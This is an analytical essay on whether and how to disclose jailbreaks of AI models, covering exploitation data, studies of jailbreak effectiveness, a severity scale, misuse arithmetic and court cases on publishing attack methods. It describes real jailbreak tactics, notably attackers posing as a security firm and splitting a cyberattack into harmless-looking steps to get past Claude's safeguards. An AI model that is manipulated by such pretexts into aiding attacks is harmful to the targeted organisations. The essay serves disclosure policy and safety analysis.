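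Attackers who know about an undisclosed flaw tend to use it sparingly. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched data from 11 million computers for attacks that began before the flaw was disclosed. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of about ten months before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Advocates of full disclosure are therefore right that attackers sometimes know about a flaw first, but those early attackers were few and selective, and publication brought in many more.

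In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that finders had disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. On this evidence, holding back detail mainly delays attacks, which is useful if customers use the time to install a patch or an AI developer uses it to train a classifier.

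The hours around the publication of the PHP flaws are unusually well documented. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reported that Amazon's decoy servers recorded a first attempt to exploit them on 17 October, while the embargo was still in force. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the information. Details leaked a day before the planned release, according to Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, and PHP's maintainers shipped fixes on 21 October.

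Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. It then saw tens of thousands in 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by that night. These figures are rough, but the hourly rate must have risen about a hundredfold almost at once. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes the same jump on a much smaller set of decoys. A type of request that the attack depends on had not appeared there in the six weeks before 20 October, but it appeared about two and a half hours after the flaws became public.

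Very few of these attempts worked. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on the firm's decoys by 28 October and two successes, both from one address. The first came a week after publication. Another company, which protects more than 5 million WordPress websites, blocked 74,000 attempts in the first day or so and found no break-ins. In *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, Constantin (2026) reports that the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than expected. They weren't too hard for experts, though, since one security startup built a working exploit in less than a day.

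The serious damage came from attackers who could apparently write their own exploit. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described a campaign by attackers whom the security firm Dream believes to be Chinese. They scanned the internet for firewalls, narrowed a list of about 19,000 to 240 targets in four countries, and took over 24. Their exploit was unpublished, and they had apparently written it themselves for that brand of firewall. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 30 October that attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls but no WordPress sites.

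The number of attempts is a poor measure of harm, because public exploit code produced a lot of traffic from people who couldn't make it work. Withholding the code would not have stopped the firewall campaign, though withholding the explanation might have slowed it. The attackers' exploit used the same basic idea as the public ones, and most of the break-ins came two or three days after the announcement.

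PHP's maintainers could not have kept the explanation secret for long anyway, because their fixes are public code and attackers can sometimes work out a flaw by reading the patch. The developer of a hosted AI model can change a classifier on its own servers, and outsiders see only that certain requests have stopped working. A private report about a jailbreak can therefore lead to a fix without teaching attackers much.

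### Who uses jailbreaks

Attackers have been able to copy working jailbreaks from the internet. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *"Do Anything Now"*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted in online communities and elsewhere between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them worked about 95% of the time on the versions of ChatGPT the researchers tested, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. The study doesn't show who copied them.

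Threat reports, in which companies describe attacks they have detected, come closer to measuring attackers' use of published jailbreaks. Google's threat intelligence group reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) that hackers had pasted public jailbreak prompts into its Gemini chatbot, sometimes with small changes, and failed to get past its safeguards. Google was judging its own product, and a company is more likely to notice a clumsy jailbreak that fails than a good one that works. Still, the finding fits the idea that AI companies block widely copied prompts and that many attackers don't try very hard.

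More capable attackers have often done without published methods. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. The group told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the attack into steps that looked harmless one at a time. The prompt logs that Cisco's researchers recovered in 2026 contained a similar pretext. People can invent such a pretext without technical expertise, so publishing sophisticated techniques probably added nothing in these cases.

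Attackers can also choose a different model. According to Greig, the people who broke into the firewalls had Claude's coding tool installed and also used two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, whose developers release model weights for download. Someone with a reasonably capable open-weight model needs a jailbreak for Claude or ChatGPT only for tasks that the hosted model can do and the open-weight one can't. In 2026 the best hosted models are better at cyberattacks than open-weight models, so jailbreaks for those hosted models matter most.

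The most worrying evidence concerns people with much less skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a terrorist group based in Nigeria, trains its members in jailbreaking so they can fix problems with weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said without reservation that they would use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks.

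These accounts are secondhand and don't show which techniques the members learn or whether the answers have helped them build anything. But a group that runs training needs something to teach, and public jailbreaks are the obvious source. Publication also makes the biggest difference to this kind of attacker, because a fighter with a phone and no background in computing depends on what other people have posted. A state's hackers can invent a pretext themselves or hire somebody to find a jailbreak.

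### Whether the answers are any good

A model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily give useful help. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) began to doubt published success rates when they tried to reproduce a reported result that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. GPT-4 answered their translated request about explosives, but too vaguely to help anyone. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they introduced a test that scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is. Most of the 37 jailbreaks they tested did much worse than earlier papers had claimed.

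Some jailbreaks seemed to make models less competent. When researchers applied them to a model already trained not to refuse, which had no safeguard to get past, its answers often got worse. A model that has to decipher an oddly disguised request or work in an unfamiliar language has less of its ability left for answering the question.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Answers about weapons are hard to mark because few people know the right answers or want to test them, so the researchers trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, jailbroke those models, and checked their answers against known solutions. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

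These studies are a good reason to discount a finder's claim that a prompt "works", and to expect less harm from the average public jailbreak than its success rate suggests. They are less reassuring about the best jailbreaks, because the loss of ability varied a lot and the jailbreak OpenAI found in its own search barely affected GPT-5.6's skill. An attacker can try several and keep whichever gives the best answers. A much stronger model can also lose some ability and still be more useful than an older model at full strength.

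Petrie will presumably report in her paper how many of her 600 prompts got an answer. To decide about publishing, she needs to know how many of those answers would have helped someone who meant harm, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

### Grading a jailbreak by what it adds

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), is meant to combine these considerations into one rating. Graders add a jailbreak's scores on four axes to get a provisional level, from 0 (none) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical).

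| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do as much | Expert-level work, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
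| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public, or as easy to find as if it were |

The capability gain score depends partly on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model reports many vulnerabilities and most are wrong, an attacker still needs an expert to find the real ones, so the score is lower. This is a sensible way to account for the losses that Nikolić and colleagues measured.

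The scale separates skill at attacking computers from skill at using language models. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers. Ease of weaponization depends on how skilled with language models an attacker must be to use the technique once they have it. A jailbreak might produce excellent exploits but need a specialist to operate it, or it might work for anyone but produce only beginner's material.

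Capability gain also depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, a model jailbroken to find the Log4Shell flaw does the same thing today as in 2021, but the whole grade falls to zero because attackers now have other ways to find the flaw. Similarly, a jailbreak that is serious in June may be minor by December if an open-weight model has caught up, and a finder who had good reasons to withhold it may then have little reason to keep doing so.

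Publication can also raise a jailbreak's grade. If Petrie posts a method she has kept confidential, its discoverability score rises, which may push the total up a level even though neither the method nor the model has changed. A developer could then say that she had made the jailbreak more severe. She could reply that the weakness was the developer's and that the scale measures danger without assigning blame. Both would be right, and a company that quotes a high score after a disclosure ought to give the earlier score too.

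Publishing a jailbreak may, however, reduce how much later ones for the same kind of attack help attackers, so the first publication deserves the most thought. Graders compare each jailbreak with what attackers can already get, and that arguably includes a model that an earlier public jailbreak has made freely usable for that kind of attack.

The draft covers only cyberattacks. It also has no separate axis for time, although graders may raise the level when a fix will take a long time. Two jailbreaks with the same score can do very different amounts of harm if one developer needs five days to respond and the other needs three months.

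### Counting the misuses

A small calculation brings time back in. Suppose attackers who already know a method misuse it *a* times a day, and publication would add *b* misuses a day. The developer takes T0 days to fix the problem without publication and T1 days with it. The total is *a*T0 if the finder stays silent and (*a* + *b*)T1 if the finder publishes, so publication reduces misuse only when

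(*a* + *b*)T1 < *a*T0.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 2 and *b* is 8, so publication makes misuse five times as common. Suppose also that the developer takes 90 days to fix the jailbreak without pressure and 5 days after a public embarrassment.

| What the finder does | Misuses a day | Days until the fix | Total misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| Publishes at once | 10 | 5 | 50 |
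| Reports privately, and the developer acts | 2 | 14 | 28 |
| Stays silent about an open-weight model | 2 | Never | 730 a year |
| Publishes a method for an open-weight model | 10 | Never | 3,650 a year |

Publishing does much better than silence here, and would do so as long as the fix took less than 18 days. Defenders of full disclosure have this comparison in mind when they think of a lazy company. But a private report that leads to a fix in 14 days does better still. Publishing would match that only if the developer fixed the jailbreak in less than three days.

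For the open-weight model, no value of T1 helps, because there is no fix for publication to speed up. Publication adds 8 misuses a day for as long as people use the model. It is worthwhile on this count only if *b* is close to zero, which it may well be if attackers can retrain the model to stop refusing.

The private report looks best only if the developer acts on it, and Petrie can't be sure of that. If the chance that a company ignores her and takes the full 90 days is above about 14%, publishing immediately leads to fewer expected misuses than reporting privately and waiting. If she instead reports privately and publishes on day 30 when nothing has happened, the bad case comes to 110 misuses rather than 180, with 60 before publication and 50 after it. The private report is then the better choice unless the chance of being ignored is above about 27%. This is a fair case for coordinated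 disclosure at the first company, and a weaker one at the third, which has sent her only an automatic reply.

The formula also assumes that a fix ends the misuse, which is more realistic for software than for AI. If 5% of the misuse continues after the fix, there are 0.5 misuses a day with publication and 0.1 with silence. Over a year, the total is then 230 misuses with immediate publication and about 208 with silence, which reverses the earlier result. With these numbers, publication leads to less misuse than silence only if the fix stops more than about 96% of misuse. A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts may not stop that much, because people whose attempts fail can try again.

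*b* is the hardest value to guess, and the PHP episode suggests that the number of attempts is an unreliable guide to it. If only one in ten of the extra attempts gets a useful answer, *b* falls from 8 to 0.8, and publication is better than silence as long as the fix comes within 64 days. The studies of poor answers also suggest a lower *b* for ordinary public jailbreaks. For a method that defeats the best-defended models without making them less competent, *b* could be much higher than 8.

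Counting misuses also gives a phishing email the same weight as a pathogen, so someone who finds a jailbreak that helps people make pathogens should give little weight to a calculation that favours publishing by a modest margin.

Developers could replace some of these guesses with measurements. When a jailbreak becomes public, the model's developer can search its records for requests that use the same technique and compare the weeks before the posting with the weeks after. If developers did this for twenty or thirty public jailbreaks and had a specialist grade a sample of the models' answers, they could roughly estimate *a* and *b* for different kinds of method without revealing any of the methods.

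## What courts decided about publishing attack methods

Any of the companies affected by Petrie's jailbreak could ask a court to stop her from publishing her paper. Judges hearing such requests have asked whether the finder broke a particular law, contract or confidence, and have rarely tried to estimate how many attacks publication would cause. The results therefore depended heavily on how the finder got the material and what they had signed. The disputes concerned music, films, subway fares, door passes, cars and phones. No court appears to have decided whether an AI company can stop someone from publishing a jailbreak.

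### Letters, emergency orders and conference dates

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group, invited the public to defeat several technologies for protecting digital songs, including watermarks hidden in the sound. Entrants who wanted the prize money had to keep their methods confidential. Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues gave up the prize and wrote a paper on how they had defeated the watermarks.

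In an April 2001 letter, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) warned Felten's team on the group's behalf that publishing could lead to a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works or supplying tools for doing so. On 26 April the team withdrew its paper from a conference. The RIAA then said it had never intended to sue, but the researchers sued for a ruling that they could publish, in *Felten v. RIAA*. They presented the paper at a USENIX conference in August, almost four months after withdrawing it. In November a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the case because no live dispute remained, so no court ever decided whether the RIAA's reading of the law was correct.

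In July 2005 Michael Lynn planned to show the Black Hat security conference how an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had already patched the flaw he used, but his finding that such flaws could give an attacker control was new. His employer, Internet Security Systems (ISS), agreed with Cisco to cancel the talk. Lynn resigned and gave it anyway. Cisco and ISS sued him and the conference the same day, alleging that he had misused their copyrighted and secret material and broken his agreements. A day later Lynn accepted a permanent injunction, a court order that required him to hand over his material and never repeat the talk. Copies of his slides were soon online. Because he settled, the case sets no precedent, but it shows how little freedom an employee has to publish an attack method when both the employer and the product's maker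 object.

In August 2008 three MIT students were due to give a talk at DEF CON, a hacker conference, on how to forge value on Boston's subway tickets. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. On 9 August, the day before the talk, the judge in *MBTA v. Anderson* forbade the students to give out anything that would materially help someone attack the fare system. The organisers had already handed out the slides, and the MBTA itself put a confidential report by the students into the public court file.

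Ten days later another judge let the order lapse, although the MBTA wanted it extended by about five months. The Act forbids the "transmission" of harmful code or information to a computer, and the judge thought it probably didn't cover speaking to an audience. The two sides later settled, and the students agreed to help improve the fare system.

The students won their argument in court, but too late to present at their conference. Anyone who publishes on a fixed date faces the same risk, because a judge with only a few hours to decide will often think a short delay does little harm. Petrie faces less risk because she submits her paper months before publication. A frightened university or conference could still back down after a legal threat, as Felten's team did.

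### A win in Arnhem and a loss in London

Two of the rulings involved some of the same researchers and similar work, which makes them unusually useful to compare.

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless chip that NXP, a Dutch manufacturer, sold for building passes and travel cards, including London's Oyster card. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out its secret cipher by studying how cards and readers communicated, and found ways to copy cards. They warned the Dutch government and NXP in March 2008 and planned to publish in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop the paper, claiming copyright in the cipher and arguing that publication would be unlawful because of the damage it would do.

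On 18 July 2008, the court refused to block the paper, which came out on schedule. It relied on the right to freedom of expression in the European Convention on Human Rights and on the public's interest in learning about flaws in such a widely used chip. It attributed NXP's losses to the sale of a defective chip rather than to the paper.

Volkswagen went to the High Court in London to stop a paper on Megamos Crypto, the cipher in a chip that keeps a car from starting without its key. Flavio Garcia, by then at the University of Birmingham, had written it with Roel Verdult, who had also worked on the MIFARE paper, and a third researcher. They had notified the chip's maker about nine months before they meant to publish. Volkswagen alleged misuse of confidential information, and on 25 June 2013 the judge, Colin Birss, barred publication until a trial.

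The researchers had extracted the cipher from a car-key program that anyone could buy online. Birss thought that the program's makers had probably obtained the cipher improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. The researchers' legal position would have been much stronger if they had worked out the cipher from the chip itself. Birss also gave weight to the risk that publication would help thieves steal cars. The case never reached trial. The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

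The source of the cipher probably explains most of the difference between the rulings, but the two judges also applied different countries' laws to different claims, and a stolen car is a more vivid harm than a copied pass. The court blocked the second paper even though the manufacturer had received early notice. The final cut was small, which suggests that the parties could have agreed on a redaction much sooner. Volkswagen had been willing in 2013 to accept a version without the cipher, but the researchers had refused. The injunction may still have served a purpose, since one sentence can contain the detail an attacker needs.

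### Code as speech that also does something

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and by 2000 judges in the export-control cases brought by Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger had accepted that source code can be speech. That left the question of how far a law may restrict code because of what it does when someone runs it.

The leading case concerned DeCSS, a short program that removed the encryption from DVDs. Eric Corley's hacker magazine, *2600*, posted the program on its website, and eight film studios sued under the DMCA. In August 2000 a trial judge barred Corley from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to other sites that had it. The appeals court upheld the order in *Universal v. Corley* on 28 November 2001, the same day the judge in New Jersey dismissed Felten's case.

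Newman (2001), in *Universal City Studios Inc. v. Corley*, began by noting that the men who wrote the First Amendment had not been thinking about computers, or about radio, films or television either. The court's reasoning went in steps:

1. Code conveys information to people who can read it, so the First Amendment covers it.
2. Code also makes a computer do something, and that function is not speech.
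3. The DMCA restricted DeCSS because it unlocked DVDs, whatever ideas it might convey to a programmer. In legal terms the restriction was "content neutral".
4. A content-neutral restriction has to pass only a middling test, known as intermediate scrutiny. It must serve a substantial government interest that has nothing to do with suppressing ideas, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
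5. Preventing the piracy of films was such an interest, and the order against Corley passed.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to the second and third steps. In a brief for a later DVD case, EFF (2003) argued that *Corley* and a similar decision had wrongly invented a category of "functional" speech with less protection. The objection has some force, because recipes and repair manuals are also useful for what they let people do, and courts don't usually give cookbooks less protection. The court would reply that a reader has to understand a recipe and act on it, whereas DeCSS unlocks a film even for someone who doesn't understand how it works.

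George Hotz, a better-known console hacker, lost on similar grounds. In January 2011 he published material for running unauthorised software on Sony's PlayStation 3. A federal judge found that he had probably broken US copyright law and ordered him to surrender his computers and stop publishing the tools, according to The Register's *Court orders seizure of PS3 hacker's computers* (2011). Hotz settled that spring and accepted a permanent ban.

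In 2016, Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an inventor, sued the Justice Department to challenge the DMCA. Green looks for security flaws in widely used systems and reports them to manufacturers. He said that fear of the law had made him avoid examining some devices and had kept him from selling a book on how to get round access controls. Huang wanted to sell a device that would let people copy and edit protected video streams.

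The courts treated Green's book and Huang's device differently. The DMCA bans supplying products that are designed mainly to get around a lock, that have "only limited commercially significant purpose" apart from that, or that are marketed for it. The trial court concluded that Green's academic book was none of these. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2022), the appeals court in Washington left that result in place in December 2022. It reasoned that Green probably had no grounds to sue, because publishing and selling the book would not break the law. But the court held that the law could "easily" be applied to Huang's device, which would have exposed almost any streamed video to copying.

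The two men then challenged the law as a whole and lost on 2 August 2024. Pillard (2024), in *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, wrote that the DMCA regulates conduct: breaking digital locks and dealing in the means to do it. She accepted the government's comparison with selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops, which does not become expression just because the buyers want to read the books. EFF (2023), representing Green and Huang, had argued that the law burdens a vast amount of lawful speech and rarely serves its supposed purposes. Pillard answered that the law has many legitimate uses, such as against sellers of counterfeit satellite television cards, and that a few unconstitutional applications, if there were any, would not justify striking down the whole law.

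This reasoning gives an explanation more protection than a tool, but Green's book was an easy case because it was an academic work sold to teach. The court did not say how much working code a book can contain before it counts as a tool. Pillard also quoted an older Supreme Court principle that the right to publish does not carry an "unrestrained right to gather information". A researcher may therefore be free to publish a finding and still be liable for how she obtained it.

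### A flaw as somebody's trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The owner can sue someone who obtained it improperly or broke a promise to keep it secret. An industry body used this law against DeCSS in the California case *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. The state's supreme court held in 2003 that an injunction against posting a trade secret does not necessarily violate the First Amendment. But in 2004 a lower appeals court threw out the injunction because the program had spread so widely that there was probably no secret left to protect.

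In July 2026, a lawsuit over the usbliter8 exploit used this law against security research. Paradigm Shift, a Spanish security firm, had published the unpatchable iPhone exploit on 18 June and said it had coordinated the disclosure with Apple, according to 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026). Magnet Forensics, not Apple, brought the suit. Magnet sells phone-unlocking tools to police forces and governments. It alleges that Mario Del Gaudio worked on the same weakness as its exploit engineer from November 2023 to November 2024, that he later joined Paradigm Shift, and that Paradigm Shift passed off the result as original research.

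Magnet filed its suit in Atlanta on 7 July. At a hearing on 16 July, Judge Victoria Calvert found that Magnet was likely to succeed on its trade-secret and contract claims. She granted an injunction on 21 July, and *Policy Pulse* reported that the article, code and technical write-up had to be offline by the end of 23 July. She refused Magnet's request for an immediate search of the defendants' computers and accounts, leaving that to the ordinary exchange of evidence. She also remarked that Del Gaudio might have recreated the exploit from memory without copying any files. Chawake thinks this could shape the rest of the case. It also suggests that people who change jobs could face similar claims even if they take no files with them.

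The order is preliminary. Magnet alleges that its former engineer broke a promise and that a competitor took the credit. Paradigm Shift maintains that its research was independent, and as of late July the court had not yet tried that question. If the firm is right, the order will have suppressed lawful research in the meantime.

In the earlier cases, NXP and Volkswagen could say that publication endangered people who used their products. Magnet instead claimed harm to itself, since its business depends on the flaw staying secret. The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026) reported that Magnet told the court disclosure caused it "irreparable harm" because its tool gave investigators access to evidence they could not otherwise reach. The public may benefit when police can unlock a suspect's phone, but owners of the affected phones also have an interest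 in knowing that somebody can, and the injunction did not fix the flaw on their phones.

Apple's cooperation did not protect Paradigm Shift either. Coordinated disclosure settles matters between the person who finds a flaw and the product's maker, but someone else may still claim to own what the finder knows. *Policy Pulse* adds that promises not to pursue researchers under anti-hacking laws have no effect on a trade-secret or contract claim.

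### Which claims stopped publication, and for how long

| Case | Claim | Effect on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, 2001 | Threat under the DMCA | Almost four months' delay, with no court order |
| Corley, 2001 | Supplying a tool, under the DMCA | Permanent ban on one site, while copies stayed up elsewhere |
| Lynn, 2005 | Copyright, trade secrets and contract | Talk already given, then a permanent ban on repeating it |
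| NXP, 2008 | Copyright and unlawful harm | None |
| MBTA, 2008 | Anti-hacking law | Ten days, long enough to stop the talk |
| Volkswagen, 2013 | Breach of confidence | Two years, then published without one sentence |
| Green, 2024 | Researcher's challenge to the DMCA | No order, and the courts found that the book was outside the ban |
| Magnet, 2026 | Trade secrets and contract | Taken down after five weeks, pending trial |

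The argument that publication would help criminals usually failed when it was the only one. NXP lost with that argument, and the MBTA could not convince the court that a hacking statute covered a lecture. The orders that lasted all had a more specific basis, such as a statute against a kind of tool, a duty of confidence or an agreement. The sample is only eight disputes, and it is biased because a company that stops publication with a private letter leaves no court judgment. Threats therefore probably stop more research than these cases suggest.

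Even a plaintiff who wins can rarely get published information back. The judge in the Hotz case first ordered him to "retrieve" the code he had distributed, but later accepted that this was impossible, according to Techdirt's *Judge Admits She Was Wrong To Order Playstation Jailbreaker To 'Retrieve' Code*. In October 2013, a court in Idaho ordered a small firm, Southfork Security, to disable its website in a dispute over software. eDiscovery Law's *Court Orders Imaging to Ensure Preservation of Self-Proclaimed Hacker’s ESI* notes that the judge relied partly on the defendants' description of themselves as hackers. Two weeks later, he denied a further motion after learning that the source code was already public. Because published information is so hard to retrieve, plaintiffs have a reason to sue before publication. Finders who fear a lawsuit have a reason to publish without warning anyone,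 which works against coordinated disclosure.

### A jailbreak paper

A paper like Petrie's, which explains a method she found through her own experiments, resembles the MIFARE paper and Green's book. If the AI company sued, it would be asking a court to suppress a true account of how its product fails, and it would have trouble claiming the method as its secret if it first learned of the method from her report. An American court might also follow the MBTA ruling and hold that explaining an attack to people is different from sending one to a computer.

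Petrie is most vulnerable to a contract claim because she broke the terms of her customer accounts. A company could close the accounts and might sue for breach, but it is less clear that a judge would forbid publication for that reason. None of the eight cases tested that question. Lynn settled, and the contract claim in the Magnet case comes from a working relationship, in which a promise of secrecy is more specific than anything in a consumer's terms of use. Petrie would be in a far worse position if she had signed the second company's non-disclosure agreement. Felten's team avoided such an agreement by forgoing the prize.

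The Volkswagen and Magnet cases show why a researcher might keep dated notes on how she found a jailbreak. If one of her students had worked a summer job at a red-teaming firm and suggested the key step, the firm could claim the method as a trade secret, as Magnet did, even if none of the AI companies objected to her publishing it. Companies that keep private catalogues of jailbreaks have a commercial reason to bring such a claim.

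The older cases are least helpful for predicting how a court would weigh danger, because they involved lost fares, pirated films and stolen cars. A judge who hears that a paper could help someone make a nerve agent may be much more willing to block its publication, whatever legal claim the lawyers bring. That alone would be a good reason for a researcher to leave dangerous answers out of the paper.

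### An attack tool

Petrie's code is easier for a court to restrict, since under *Corley* and the ruling on Huang's device, a law can restrict a program because of what it does. But a company still needs a statute that covers jailbreak tools, and the DMCA fits them awkwardly. The DMCA protects measures that control access to a copyrighted work, whereas a safety classifier controls whether a paying customer gets an answer about explosives. The customer already has permission to use the model, and the company may not own any copyright in the answer.

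American appeals courts disagree about how closely a DMCA claim has to relate to copying. Pillard describes the split in a footnote and takes no side. The Federal Circuit held in 2004, in a case about garage-door openers, that breaking a digital lock is unlawful only if it has a reasonable relationship to copyright infringement. On that view, a company would struggle to bring a claim over most jailbreaks, since they aren't meant to copy anything. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2010, holding the maker of a game-playing bot liable because the bot evaded software that kept cheats out of an online game. A chatbot's developer could argue that its classifier serves much the same purpose as that software, and the Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. No court appears to have ruled on that argument, and the comparison is far from perfect because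 the game's operator was guarding images and sounds that it had created.

If the DMCA did apply, how the author presents the tool would matter. Code that Petrie releases so that developers can repeat a test after every update has an obvious purpose besides getting past safeguards. The same code advertised as a way to free every chatbot from its rules would look more like a tool marketed for circumvention.

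Working prompts have features of both a paper and a tool. A prompt is often written in plain English, which makes it look like ordinary speech, but someone can paste it into a chatbot without understanding it, just as people could use DeCSS without understanding encryption. *Corley* suggests that a judge would consider what the prompt does as well as what it expresses. If so, a collection of 600 ready-made prompts is harder to defend than a page explaining why they work.

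### A leaked system prompt

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. People often get chatbots to reveal these instructions and then post them. Because the company wrote the text, posting it is closer to the trade-secret cases than publishing a jailbreak paper is. Copying the text word for word may also raise a copyright claim that describing it would not.

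If an employee leaked the prompt, the Magnet case is a close guide. The case is harder to judge if a user got the model to print the prompt just by chatting with it. US trade-secret law permits reverse engineering but counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. It is unclear whether lying to a chatbot is misrepresentation under that law, or whether a company has taken reasonable steps to protect a prompt that its own product will reveal to a persistent user.

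In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, filed a lawsuit in Massachusetts federal court that raised these questions. It alleged that a competitor, Pathway Medical, used a doctor's credentials to get access to the chatbot and then tricked it into revealing its system prompt. The allegation about credentials gives OpenEvidence an easier case than it would have against an ordinary user, and no court appears to have decided the broader questions.

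A similar issue arises when competitors collect a model's answers in bulk to train their own models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. A court could rule against the use of false accounts without deciding whether an answer a model gives to a legitimate user can be a trade secret.

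Someone who reposts a prompt that is already widely available online has the best defence, because *Bunner* suggests that the prompt is no longer secret by then. The person who first posted it can't rely on this defence.

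## Legal protection for good-faith testing

Petrie broke the terms of her customer accounts to find her jailbreak, so she faces a legal risk even if a court lets her publish. Software researchers had the same problem for years before copyright officials, prosecutors and companies gave them partial protection. Some of that protection extends to people who test AI models, but it shields them more from lawsuits than from losing their accounts.

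### Three ways to get into trouble

Good-faith testers are most likely to get into trouble for breaching a company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking, with no clear exception for research. The paper reports that four companies suspended accounts during public-interest research. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, repeatedly lost access to the image generator Midjourney while investigating whether it copied films.

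Researchers often need the account they test with for their other work, so the threat of a ban affects what they study. Some told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder attacks or shared findings only with close contacts. The sample was informal and left out anyone who had been too worried to start testing.

Computer-misuse law carries heavier penalties. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Two rulings make it unlikely that breaking a website's terms is enough to violate the Act, a reading that would make every jailbreaker a criminal. In one of them, *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to open fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination, and a federal judge in Washington held that violating the sites' terms would not by itself break the Act.

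The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive did not matter. The test was whether the gates to the database were "up or down", meaning whether he was allowed into it at all. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can limit access or only a technical barrier can.

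A paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot probably still has authorized access to it. The company could argue that its classifier is a separate barrier to certain answers, but the customer isn't opening anyone's files. The legal risk rises sharply if the company bans the customer. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held a firm liable for continuing to use Facebook's site after Facebook had told it to stop. If a company closed Petrie's account, she would be unwise to continue testing under a colleague's name.

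Companies sometimes call this kind of testing hacking. Longpre and colleagues point out that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have claims dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT.

The third risk comes from section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans breaking digital locks and supplying tools to break them. The ban can cover the lock on a car's software, even if the person breaking it only wants to look for flaws.

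### What security researchers won

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks. In 2015 the Librarian granted one for good-faith security research on consumer devices, cars and some medical implants, but delayed most of it for a year. The 2018 version dropped the list of devices. The 2021 version dropped a condition that the research break no other law. Under that condition, a researcher in a dispute under the hacking statute could also lose the copyright exemption.

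The exemption applies only if researchers lawfully own the device or have permission from whoever runs the computer, so it offers little protection to someone testing a company's hosted service. It also covers only breaking the lock, because the Librarian cannot exempt the supply of tools. A researcher who lawfully breaks a lock could still face a claim for sharing the program used to do it.

In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the hacking statute. Its definition of such research closely follows the one in the copyright exemption. The researcher must be testing for or correcting a flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve security. Someone who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify. *Policy Pulse* reported in May 2026 that the policy was still in force but did not bind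 courts, state prosecutors or companies that sue.

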